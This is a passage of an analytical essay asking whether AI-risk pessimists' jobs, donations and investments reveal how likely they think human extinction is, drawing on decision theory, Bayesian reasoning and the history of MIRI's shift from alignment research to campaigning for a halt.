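Tallinn has moved towards political work. He told Manifold that when he began, about seventeen years earlier, he focused almost entirely on supporting a few small research groups and trying to win academic attention for the subject. Later he tried to persuade legislators, and he now wants to create public demand for rules. One of his reasons is doubt about whether technical grants help or harm, since much of the AI safety community's research has also helped companies make AI more capable. That doubt could lead funders away from technical work however likely they think doom is, so the shift is not good evidence that Tallinn now thinks doom is more likely.

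Small donors have less reason to balance their giving. In *My 2025 donations so far* (2025), a donor explains that he used to give on behalf of the AI safety community but now backs projects that he personally is unusually excited about. He controls only a tiny part of the community's money and has spent a long time developing unusual views, so he thinks he can achieve more by betting on them. A near-certain pessimist with a few thousand dollars could reason the same way and give it all to a campaign for a ban. If she gave it to alignment research, she could not justify the choice by saying that somebody had to fund it in case it works, because larger donors already do.

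### Why a worried investor buys shares in AI companies

Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic look like stronger evidence against him than his grants do. He has given different reasons for investing at different times. In Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", hoping that worried investors could steer these companies towards safety. By then he thought the plan had failed. He told Manifold that he had not wanted a seat on Anthropic's board, because it would have been a conflict of interest with his work for groups such as the Future of Life Institute, and that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

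In an online exchange with critics, he said his policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that Anthropic would have found other investors, because well-known founders have no trouble raising money. He can also give away more when he is richer, and he thinks his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

The last of these reasons is a hedge in the financial sense. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. A sum invested in AI shares grows to $300 million if progress is fast and $100 million if it is slow, while the same sum in other shares grows to $200 million either way. Both investments average $200 million, but the AI shares provide more money if progress is fast, which is when Tallinn thinks it would do more good.

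Critics can still say that Tallinn's money or name helped start another competitor in the AI race. He concedes that having safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of the company and partly because he thought a stake would bias his judgement. Tallinn said that the worry about signalling had given him pause too, and that he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky around that time. But he didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

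This policy makes sense even if he expects a bad outcome, as long as he can sell the shares and spend the money while there is still time for it to help. He admitted that it works badly if AI arrives very soon, because investors can't easily sell stakes in private companies, as Anthropic then was. If he came to expect catastrophe within a year or two, he should stop buying and give away whatever he could sell. An observer could learn more about his beliefs from that change than from the original investments.

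## How much a choice of work can tell us about a credence

Critics who infer a researcher's credence from her job need a method for deriving probabilities from choices. Economists and philosophers have had one for about a century, but it relies on an assumption that fails badly when one possible outcome is the end of humanity.

### Getting probabilities from bets

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out the idea in an essay published in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its standard form in 1954. In a simple version, you want to know how likely Maria thinks it is to rain tomorrow, so you let her choose between $100 if it rains and $100 if a spinning wheel stops on red. If red covers half the wheel and she picks rain, she must think rain is at least as likely as not. You then enlarge the red area until she no longer cares which bet she gets. If that happens when red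 covers 70% of the wheel, her credence in rain is 70%.

Savage proved, without using the wheel, that if a person's preferences among bets are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as though she multiplied the value of each result by its probability. One requirement is that the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. If Maria would rather bet on rain than on snow for a $100 prize, she should also prefer rain for a $5 prize.

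The method assumes that $100 is worth as much to Maria on a wet day as on a dry one. If rain makes her so miserable that money can't cheer her up, she will turn down bets on rain that she expects to win, and you will wrongly conclude that she expects sunshine. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value ("utility") of the prize depends on how the world turns out (its "state").

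### Mr. Smith's bets

The best-known example comes from a letter by the economist Robert Aumann, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes Mr. Smith a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife has good reason to want his opinion. She asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

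Suppose Mr. Smith thinks her chances of survival are even. Baccelli describes four ways her death might change how he values money, and each misleads the decision theorist differently.

- He might become more cautious, so that *x* dollars are worth only √*x* to him after her death. With a prize of $100, his bets would suggest that she has a 1 in 11 chance of dying. With a prize of $9, they would suggest 1 in 4.
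- He might give up worldly things and find money a burden. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death.
- He might enjoy every dollar half as much. His bets would be perfectly consistent and would suggest a 1 in 3 chance of death.
- He might be so devastated that money means nothing to him. His bets would again be consistent, and would suggest that she cannot die.

We can tell that something is wrong with the bets of a cautious or ascetic Mr. Smith, because they don't fit any set of probabilities. But the bets of a downhearted or devastated Mr. Smith show no sign of a problem. For example, a devastated Mr. Smith who thinks his wife has an even chance of dying bets exactly like a husband who is sure she will live.

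The problem can arise without strong emotions. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld illustrated it with two currencies. In a simplified version, one dollar will buy 100 yen if party A wins an election and 200 yen if party B wins. A woman is indifferent between a bet that pays $1 if A wins and one that pays $1 if B wins. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whoever wins will infer that she thinks the parties equally likely to win. She must also be indifferent between 100 yen if A wins and 200 yen if B wins, since those are the same bets. A second observer, who assumes that a yen is worth the same to her whoever wins, will infer that she thinks A twice as likely to win as B, and her choices can't show which observer is right.

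### From bets to jobs

Human extinction would put everyone in the position of the devastated husband, since nobody would be left to spend the winnings. Someone who refuses a bet that pays out after doom may think doom impossible or almost certain. (An arrangement like Bryan Caplan's bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the pessimist gets his money first, avoids part of this problem.)

Savage answered by describing the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and she is alive" and "$50 and she is dead" count as different prizes. As Baccelli points out, people would then have to rank bets that make no sense. One such bet about AI would award "$50 and humanity has survived" if humanity had died out.

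A job in alignment research is even harder to interpret than a bet, because the researcher is trying to change the outcome rather than just profit from it. Baccelli discusses an archer who is offered $100 if he misses a target. The archer may accept because he plans to miss, so his acceptance doesn't show that he thinks he is a bad shot. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* covers the more general problem that someone may think an event would be more or less likely if she bet on it. One alignment researcher barely changes humanity's chances by taking a job, but that small change is her reason for taking it.

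Her choice therefore reveals only the product of the chance that the work succeeds and how much she values success. Suppose Anna thinks alignment research has a 5% chance of working and values success at 20 units, while Ben thinks it has a 50% chance and values success at 2 units. Each of them expects 1 unit from research (0.05 × 20 = 0.5 × 2 = 1). Both will turn down a comfortable job worth 0.8 units and take one worth 1.2 units. Their choices will not show which of them is the pessimist, whatever salary they are offered.

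Critics who say that Anna must secretly agree with Ben assume that she values success about as much as he does. This is a poor assumption, because people differ greatly in how much weight they give to the survival of humanity and to future generations.

An observer could try to measure the value of success separately. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proved that this can be done with imaginary choices in which the probabilities are given. For example, the observer could ask Anna and Ben to compare a comfortable job worth 1 unit with an imaginary machine that has a known chance of making alignment succeed. Anna would be indifferent if the machine had a 5% chance of working, and Ben if it had a 50% chance, so she values success at 20 units and he values it at 2. Dividing the value each places on their research by the value they place on success gives their real credences.

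Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs this sort of information, which choices alone don't provide. Karni and Schmeidler's method asks Mr. Smith to compare "$100 and the operation has succeeded" with "$0 and the operation has failed". Nobody will ever face that choice, so the observer has to rely on what people say they would prefer. A critic who doesn't trust Anna's stated odds of doom would therefore still have to rely on her word about an imaginary machine.

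Anna's and Ben's beliefs may still differ even if no choice could distinguish them. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek examine several attempts to reduce degrees of belief to bets or preferences, conclude that all fail, and recommend treating degree of belief as a basic concept. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has opinions about what is likely but no preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* similarly holds that two descriptions of a person can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The difference also matters in practice. Mrs. Smith wants to know her chances of surviving, and a government that consults Anna and Ben wants to know the chance of doom rather than which jobs they will accept.

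### Staying as evidence

A choice can be evidence about a credence even if it can't measure one. Suppose a researcher says that doom is 95% likely. She may be sincere, or she may be a secret moderate who expects about 50%. Before we look at her career, we think the odds are 4 to 1 that she is sincere. Then we learn that she has stayed in alignment research.

How much her staying should change our minds depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which here is the probability that she would stay if she is sincere, divided by the probability that she would stay if she is secretly a moderate. Suppose 60% of sincere near-certain pessimists would stay, and 80% of secret moderates would. The ratio is then 60/80, or three quarters. If we were 80% confident that she is sincere, our odds were 4 to 1. Multiplying them by three quarters gives 3 to 1, so our confidence falls to 75%. These numbers are illustrative,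 because nobody has measured the real rates.

| Sincere pessimists who would stay | Secret moderates who would stay | Odds that a researcher who stays is sincere | Probability that she is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 40% | 80% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5% | 80% | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The critics are right that staying counts against sincerity if near-certainty makes people at all more likely to quit. For example, a ratio of three quarters would reduce even odds of sincerity to 3 to 4. But the critics would need something like the last row, where almost every sincere pessimist quits, to conclude that a researcher is probably *not* sincere. Anyone who finds the small-chance reply or comparative advantage plausible should expect a figure much nearer the top of the table. The conclusion also depends on how suspicious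 a person was to begin with.

We would learn more from a researcher leaving than from one staying. At the original rates, 40% of sincere pessimists and 20% of secret moderates would leave, so a departure would double the odds of sincerity to 8 to 1.

Each further year of work is not independent evidence. If she stayed the first year because she counts expected lives, or because she likes her colleagues, she will probably stay the second year for the same reason, so the second year adds very little. Multiplying the odds by three quarters for each of ten years would therefore overstate the evidence, turning 4 to 1 odds of sincerity into more than 4 to 1 against.

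### Pay, curiosity and a stake in the future

People stay in jobs for many reasons unrelated to how likely they think doom is. They need the salary, find the problems interesting, like their colleagues, or enjoy being respected for their skill. These motives weaken the critics' evidence because they make both sincere pessimists and secret moderates more likely to stay. Suppose that, in the example above, good pay and interesting problems would keep half of those who would otherwise leave. Then 80% of sincere pessimists and 90% of secret moderates would stay, and learning that a researcher stayed would lower the odds that they are sincere only from 4 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1.

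The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier labs about their motives, at length and off the record. She described what she heard to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, in a conversation recorded on 4 June 2026. According to Sun, it is not uncommon for lab researchers to put the chance that AI kills everybody at something like 10%. These researchers are high-estimate at most, so what they told her can't show how a near-certain pessimist thinks. But she did ask them directly why they build something they consider so dangerous, and whether it felt dissonant.

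Sun thinks the most common answer was that the risks are worth taking because AI could end disease and make nearly everything cheap. She also found that many believe somebody will build superintelligence anyway. Researchers who think this may hope to make the technology a little safer from the inside, and feel they might as well get rich too. Some want equity in an AI company because they fear that human labour will soon be worth very little, and that people who own no part of the industry will fall into a "permanent underclass". A friend doing a doctorate at Berkeley told Sun that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to get jobs at the labs.

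Sun says that if she thought her work had a 10% chance of killing everybody, and a very high chance of destroying millions of jobs, she probably wouldn't do it. The researchers' answers suggest that they differ from her in what they hope to gain and in what they think would happen if they quit. An observer who assumed that everyone shared her values might instead conclude that the researchers don't believe the 10% estimate.

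A few of the people Sun met don't much care whether humans stay in charge. One told her at a conference workshop that he worried more about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in control after AGI. Sun does not think this view is common at the labs. But it is an extreme case of state-dependent utility, and someone who held it could work on AI at any credence in doom, because the outcome that others dread would not seem so bad to him.

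Some of the motives Sun describes fit a 99% credence in doom better than others. A near-certain pessimist can enjoy a salary and good colleagues as much as anyone before any catastrophe. But shares that pay off in a transformed economy are useful only to someone who expects a fair chance of being alive in it. So if a man said that doom was 99% likely and that he had joined a lab to secure his family's place in the world after AGI, critics would have good reason to doubt his number. The same doubt doesn't apply to the people Sun interviewed, who put doom at 10% and so expect to survive.

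Michael Dickens wrote in an online discussion that he found it hard to trust that AI safety people really care about AI safety. He said that many have worked at AI companies and stand to gain financially if AI advances faster. He also said that many enjoy machine learning and "unsurprisingly" come to believe that doing machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. He asked whether those who oppose a pause do so for ethical reasons or because a pause would interrupt their careers. He added that it could make sense for a selfish person with a moderate credence in doom, say below 25%, to speed AI up in the hope of living forever. Some people had told him that this was their motive, and he suspected that others kept it secret.

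Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind safety researcher who had declined to call for a ban, replied that reducing existential risk was a fairly large part of his own motivation, though far from all of it. He was very confident that many colleagues sincerely cared about the risk. He said they had often entered the field because arguments about it convinced them, and they complained when their team's work seemed to have drifted away from reducing it. He added that people who only wanted to do enjoyable machine learning could do it in plenty of other places. He would be shocked if as many as half of the safety researchers he had in mind were not highly motivated by the risk. But he thought scepticism about senior leaders was more reasonable, because their incentives are messier.

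Nanda knows these people and Dickens was partly guessing, so Nanda has better evidence on whether they care. But Nanda also works at a lab and has reason to think well of his colleagues. And people can care about a risk and still stay for the pay, as Nanda allowed when he said that people largely don't have a single motive.

The discussion turned to Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Sevilla had written that he put the chance of AI being bad for humans on balance at 15% but still supported faster development. He wanted his older relatives to live to benefit from it, and would not endanger his family and the current generation for a small reduction in long-term risk. Someone who knew only that he favoured speed might have guessed that he thought the danger negligible. Even with his explanation, participants could not agree on whether concern about the risk was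 among his real motives, so outsiders who know only a person's job title should expect to have more trouble judging that person's motives.

Self-interest may also affect the number itself. A researcher who wants to feel good about a well-paid job at a lab has a reason to persuade herself that the risk is low. Sun says that "doomer" has become an insult among Silicon Valley's start-ups and investors, though less so at the labs, which gives people in start-ups and investing a social reason to say the risk is low. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun, notes in her summary that technical safety work seems more insulated from this stigma. Where pessimism earned respect, people would have a social reason to say the risk is high, so a high stated number would be weaker evidence of what they believe.

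### The people nobody counts

Critics usually look at pessimists who are still in the field. Suppose 100 researchers say that doom is 95% likely, and that 80 of them are sincere and 20 are secret moderates. At the illustrative rates above, 48 of the sincere pessimists and 16 of the moderates stay. The other 36 leave, including 32 of the sincere pessimists.

Forty percent of the sincere pessimists quit because of their odds, so a critic who then visits the research institutes won't meet them there. She will meet 64 people who say 95%, all still doing research, and it will seem to her that nobody who states such odds acts on them by quitting. Some people leave publicly, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic with a warning. Someone who decides the cause is hopeless and moves home to be near her parents may never tell anyone why.

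This selection effect slightly supports the critics, since the share of sincere people among those who remain has fallen from 80% to 75%. But it weakens their case more, because testing their claim that true believers would quit requires knowing how many people quit out of everyone who came to hold the belief. Someone would have to record researchers' stated credences and find out years later what all of them were doing, including those who had lost touch with the field.

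Selection also affects how the remaining researchers behave. Dickens complained that people in AI safety call new evidence of rapid AI progress "exciting", when by their own account it may bring their deaths closer. Nanda answered that anybody who felt the full weight of every advance would soon burn out, so the people left in the field largely don't feel it. If he is right, their calm reflects their ability to bear the work more than their beliefs.

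Another participant argued that the industry also filters people by their opinions. On this view, the AI safety field depends on the technology business for money and status, so its members tend to settle each worry in a way that lets development continue, and those who object lose out. The researchers who remain could all be sincere and still be a biased sample. This filtering applies most obviously to the labs. An organisation like MIRI, whose leaders want development to stop, would presumably select for different views.

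### Beliefs that people profess but do not act on

A critic might accept all this and still feel that there is something odd about how pessimists hold their belief. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen has a theory that might describe it. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that many religious people hold their doctrines with a different attitude from the one they take to ordinary facts. He calls this attitude "religious credence". (It is a way of holding an idea, not a probability.)

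Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part II*, in which Van Leeuwen sketches the theory, gives "there is a ditch in front of me" as an example of a factual belief. You use this belief wherever you are and drop it if you look down and see no ditch. Religious credences work differently. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Religion as Make-Believe*, a review of his later book, describes people who affirm at a Passover Seder that God spared their firstborn sons but readily accept elsewhere that the story is historically false. They choose the attitude, partly to express who they are, and contrary evidence doesn't move them because they never held the story as fact.

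Such people aren't lying, which is why Van Leeuwen titled a short account of his view *Between Fakers and Fanatics* (2015). He also says there that a person can in principle have a religious credence about anything, just as she can imagine anything. So someone could hold "AI will almost certainly kill everyone" as a creed that marks her as a member of a community that takes the danger seriously. She would be sincere, but critics would be right that she doesn't expect doom in the way she expects the ditch.

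A pessimist's alignment research can't show whether her pessimism is a factual belief or something closer to a creed. Even a religious credence guides behaviour in its own setting, so people who hold one pray in church. We would likewise expect the pessimist to do alignment research at the office whichever kind of belief she held. Her behaviour outside work could tell us more, for example whether the belief affects how she plans for old age.

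How a pessimist responds to evidence and argument also helps show whether her pessimism is a factual belief or a creed, and the best-known pessimists look more like people with factual beliefs. Roman Yampolskiy gave up on controlling advanced AI only after years of trying, and Yudkowsky says that he too was once less pessimistic. People also convert to creeds, and both men became more alarmed, so it would be stronger evidence if good news made them less pessimistic. But both also use the belief as a premise when reasoning about what to do. Yudkowsky's case against violence, for instance, depends on which actions would prevent extinction.

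Jaan Tallinn, the funder who gives a high estimate of AI risk but doesn't lose sleep over it, is hard to judge by any simple test. His belief seems to guide his largest decisions without affecting his mood.

Van Leeuwen's theory is disputed. In 2017 the philosopher Neil Levy rejected its distinction between religious and factual beliefs, arguing that both shift with how intuitive an idea feels at the moment. Van Leeuwen defended the distinction in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) offers a different explanation for many of the cases, though not all. When people don't act as we would expect believers to, the reason is often what they believe rather than a special attitude towards it.

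That explanation fits AI pessimists well. Suppose a person believes, as firmly as she believes in the ditch, that AI will probably kill everyone at some unknown date and that she can do very little about it. She will still buy groceries, answer her emails and go to work, because the belief gives her no reason to do otherwise. People in cities that expect a major earthquake live in much the same way.

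A choice of work can also suggest that people hold a belief more firmly than they admit, the opposite of what critics infer about the near-certain pessimists. Qureshi suspected that much of the extreme talk in Silicon Valley was posturing and edgy humour. Sun agreed that the "permanent underclass" is in many ways a joke and that most people don't literally believe in it. But she has talked with many young workers who tried to get jobs at AI labs specifically because they feared ending up in it.

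## How MIRI's work changed as its pessimism deepened

If a pessimist's stated odds guide what she does, her work should change when the odds do. MIRI is the best-documented case, because its leaders have explained their plans in public for many years and became much more pessimistic over that time. They moved from technical research to campaigning for a halt, but they lost faith in their own research more than two years before they took up campaigning, and they gave different reasons for the two changes.

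### Research as the main activity

According to MIRI's own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it focused on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions.

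In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to think that dangerous AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added a more engineering-heavy research programme, which became their main focus. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, hoped to find a new way to build AI that people could align, without the training methods behind today's systems. MIRI kept most of this work secret.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Slow progress was part of the reason for stopping. He thought the field faced a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly should be replaced by one with a real chance of success.

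Soares had no such project to turn to. He and MIRI's other research leaders were also pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen from others. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the failed project, and others explored new ideas. MIRI's yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

These dates weaken the critics' best example, the technical research MIRI did while its leaders already thought it would almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky says he fought hardest when survival looked closer to a 50% chance. By April 2022, when he published "Death With Dignity", he and Soares had already stopped making alignment research their own main work. That year, a MIRI employee explained that the existing projects were moving too slowly, given how soon the two men expected AGI. Without a dated series of Yudkowsky's estimates, nobody can say exactly how much research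 he did at which odds, but he seems to have done most of it before he became nearly certain of failure.

The critics' case is stronger for 2021 and 2022. MIRI continued to support its older research on a smaller scale, and the same employee still thought that trying to solve alignment directly was the most useful thing the world could do. The employee wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, and said it would be crazy not to fund anybody whose ideas offered even slight hope. So while Yudkowsky was telling readers that humanity would not solve the problem, people at his institute were still encouraging others to work on it. They could defend this with the small-chance reply, since they knew of no better route to survival.

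### The turn to governments and the public

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and people outside the field began to take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky gave a widely heard podcast interview in February 2023, and in March *TIME* published his call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. MIRI's leaders had not expected such a good reception.

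In October 2023, MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Malo Bourgon, who had handled much of the institute's daily business for years, replaced Soares as its head. Soares wrote in the full announcement that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths, but that growing awareness of AI had opened up new social and political possibilities. He thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

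In a January 2024 strategy update, Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would now likely take priority over research at MIRI. He thought it very unlikely that the alignment field could move fast enough to prevent extinction. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had put much more hope in some technical solution than in an international agreement, but it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful about public communication. Policy efforts still seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

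The communications strategy that followed (MIRI, 2024) has a single objective, to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had told its author, Gretta Duleba, that MIRI should be more diplomatic. She rejected the advice because she thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. As a fallback, she asked governments and labs to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development later.

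The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in that month's newsletter that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time.

### What MIRI does now

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) reported that it had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned it.

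Most of MIRI's current research is about how to stop AI development. Its governance team studies questions such as whether inspectors could monitor the chips used to train advanced models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on that team, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes six more governance papers and a news service, AI StopWatch, where staff post daily. The service also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those will listen to it about extinction. The latest posts on MIRI's website in early December 2026 include memos on AI agents that could operate without human help and on China's interest in international rules.

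In the December 2025 appeal, MIRI's staff said they still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research. They planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. The research figure also covers most of the governance team's work, so alignment research makes up less than 28% of the budget, and probably much less.

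### The delay

A critic might say that someone who really expected everyone to die would not take two years to change their plans. The table shows how long before or after "Death With Dignity" each step came.

| Date | Step | Time from the April 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Soares reports that the main research project has largely failed | 15 months before |
| February 2023 | Yudkowsky's podcast interview begins a wave of public outreach | 10 months after |
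| October 2023 | MIRI announces that technical research is no longer its top priority | 18 months after |
| January 2024 | Bourgon publishes the new strategy | 21 months after |
| June 2024 | The agent foundations team leaves | 27 months after |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book | 41 months after |

The first ten months are the hardest to excuse. Writing an article for a general magazine takes little effort, and someone who sees almost no other hope should try long shots that easy. Yudkowsky could answer that there was no audience before ChatGPT, but he was surprised by the reception in 2023, which suggests he had given up on the public too soon. This is a fair criticism of his judgement. But it is weak evidence about his credence, because someone who put the chance of doom at 50% would have had just as good a reason to try.

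The rest of the delay seems to have come from having to turn a research institute into a campaign group. MIRI had recruited people for their technical skill, and Duleba said her plans were held back mainly by a shortage of communications staff. A reader complained that MIRI's end-of-year update (MIRI 2024) contained barely any details of what the institute had done that year. A member of the communications team replied that much of the year's energy had gone into hiring and starting new teams.

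In the earlier retraining example, two unproductive years were worth it if more than four years remained. MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast put AGI nine years away, which would leave enough time for a slow start.

MIRI's description of itself also lagged behind its change in priorities. In his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum on AI in November 2023, Bourgon (2023) said that the institute studied "the technical challenges" of making smarter-than-human AI safe. He did not mention in that sentence that technical research had lost its priority a month earlier, so the official description was an outdated guide to MIRI's beliefs.

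One member of staff dissented from the change in a footnote to the January 2024 strategy, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. Soares had even more reason to make that argument for himself, if he had wanted an excuse to stay in research. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he is the primary author of most of its agent foundations agenda, and he was previously a software engineer at Google. However, he gave up less than this suggests, because by then he had no line of research that he believed in.

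### Other explanations for the shift

The failure of the 2017 project is enough to explain why MIRI's leaders abandoned it, whatever they thought about doom. But researchers whose project fails usually join another, and someone who secretly put the chance of doom at 30% would have found several alignment programmes worth joining in 2021. Yudkowsky and Soares rejected nearly all of them because they thought other researchers were avoiding the hard part of the problem. We would expect this of people who think alignment is nearly hopeless, though pride in their own approach could have had the same effect.

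The new public interest in 2023 is likewise enough to explain why MIRI took up campaigning. Senator Chuck Schumer opened the Senate forum by asking the attendees for their p(doom), which nobody at MIRI would have predicted at the start of that year. This interest gave anyone worried about AI a good opportunity to campaign, and people with much lower estimates took it too, so MIRI's campaigning by itself is weak evidence of how likely its leaders think doom is.

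MIRI's decision to close down its alignment work is more informative than its campaigning. The institute had about two years of reserves, so leaders who privately expected better odds than they stated could have campaigned and kept the theorists too. MIRI's leaders chose to part with the theorists, which is some evidence that their stated pessimism is sincere.

Money is a poor explanation for MIRI's change of strategy. The change eventually helped MIRI's finances, but in 2023 it was a risk, because MIRI's leaders did not know whether the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for a campaign to stop AI. In 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy alone had given $4.38 million. The first fundraiser under the new strategy brought in $3.4 million, a little over half its target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the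 Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million only after that fundraiser.

More importantly, we can't infer a probability of doom from MIRI's move from research to campaigning, because it shows only which plan its leaders prefer. Suppose one person gives alignment a 1% chance of being solved in time and a lasting ban a 3% chance. If either would prevent doom and the two are independent, she thinks doom is about 96% likely. Another person gives them 15% and 45%, so she thinks doom is about 47% likely. Both think a ban is three times as likely to work, so both have reason to leave research for campaigning. The move is therefore good evidence that MIRI's leaders think alignment will come too late, which is the part of their view they state most confidently. We still have to rely on what they tell us to know how likely they think doom is overall.

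The campaigning also doesn't show that they secretly expect to survive. Both the campaign for a ban and the earlier research would be pointless if doom were certain, but even a 1% chance of survival would be a reason to pursue either.

The fundraising appeal sounds more hopeful than Yudkowsky did in 2022, when he called survival unattainable. MIRI's staff now tell donors that the default outcome is lethal but "the situation is not hopeless". A group asking for money has an obvious reason to say this. But Bourgon had already said in January 2024, when MIRI was not running a fundraiser, that the situation looked a little less bleak than a year earlier because the public conversation had changed. That good news about politics affected the pessimism suggests it is not only a creed.

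In a review of the book for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier gave critics a better example of a belief that seems not to change. She objected that Yudkowsky had formed his view when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and that he reached the same conclusions about neural networks, which work quite differently. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the type of system, only on how powerful it was and how precisely people could set its goals. On this account, neural networks make matters worse, because nobody designs their inner workings. The reply is consistent, but it also means that a very large change in the technology did nothing to reassure MIRI, whose leaders have become a little more hopeful about governments but no more hopeful about alignment.

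### The theorists who carried on

When the agent foundations team left, Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues planned to continue as independent researchers. In the comments on MIRI's (2024) newsletter, a reader asked why a group that wanted a pause would not support research on the problems the pause was meant to give people time to solve. A MIRI employee answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and thought it good that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders were not hopeful enough about that approach to keep paying for it.

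Bourgon gave a further reason in the January 2024 strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would prefer a halt long enough for scientists to enhance human intelligence, for example by running copies of human minds on computers, and for the resulting smarter people to solve alignment. Someone who believes this will not expect much from today's theorists even if a ban succeeds.

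The theorists struggled to find funding. A new umbrella organisation applied for grants on behalf of several of them and received relatively little. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He had decided to mostly stop worrying about it and get back to his research, for his "own sanity & happiness". That reason for doing research would apply at any probability of doom.

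ALTER (2024), a nonprofit in Israel, was meanwhile looking for funding for Vanessa Kosoy. Her theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider had been among MIRI's favourite public work in 2020. In a 2022 exchange with Yudkowsky, a researcher using the theory said that getting an AI to work out what humans want was tricky but "probably tractable". People who believe that have an ordinary reason to keep working on the problem. MIRI employees' answers to the 2021 survey suggest that working there never implied near-certain pessimism.

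A supporter who helped the departing team look for a new home gave a reason for slow theoretical work that a much more pessimistic person could accept. Before superintelligence arrives, there may be a short period in which AI systems can do a great deal of research under human direction. If so, theoretical work could be useful even if humans wouldn't finish it in time, as long as it was far enough along for the AI systems to continue it.

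Steven Byrnes is a clearer comparison. He puts the chance of doom at 90% and still works on alignment full time, because he believes in his line of research and has little faith in campaigns for a pause. MIRI's leaders have lost faith in their own research and think their campaign is slightly more promising. These opinions explain why he studies the brain and they lobby governments, even if both mean what they say about doom.

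## People with similar fears who left, stayed at or joined frontier labs

People with similar fears about AI have made opposite choices about working at frontier labs, which suggests that a person's job doesn't reveal how likely she thinks doom is. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Two of his colleagues agreed with him but stayed. The same month, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board while saying that the industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

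### Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. When he resigned on 8 September, he said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

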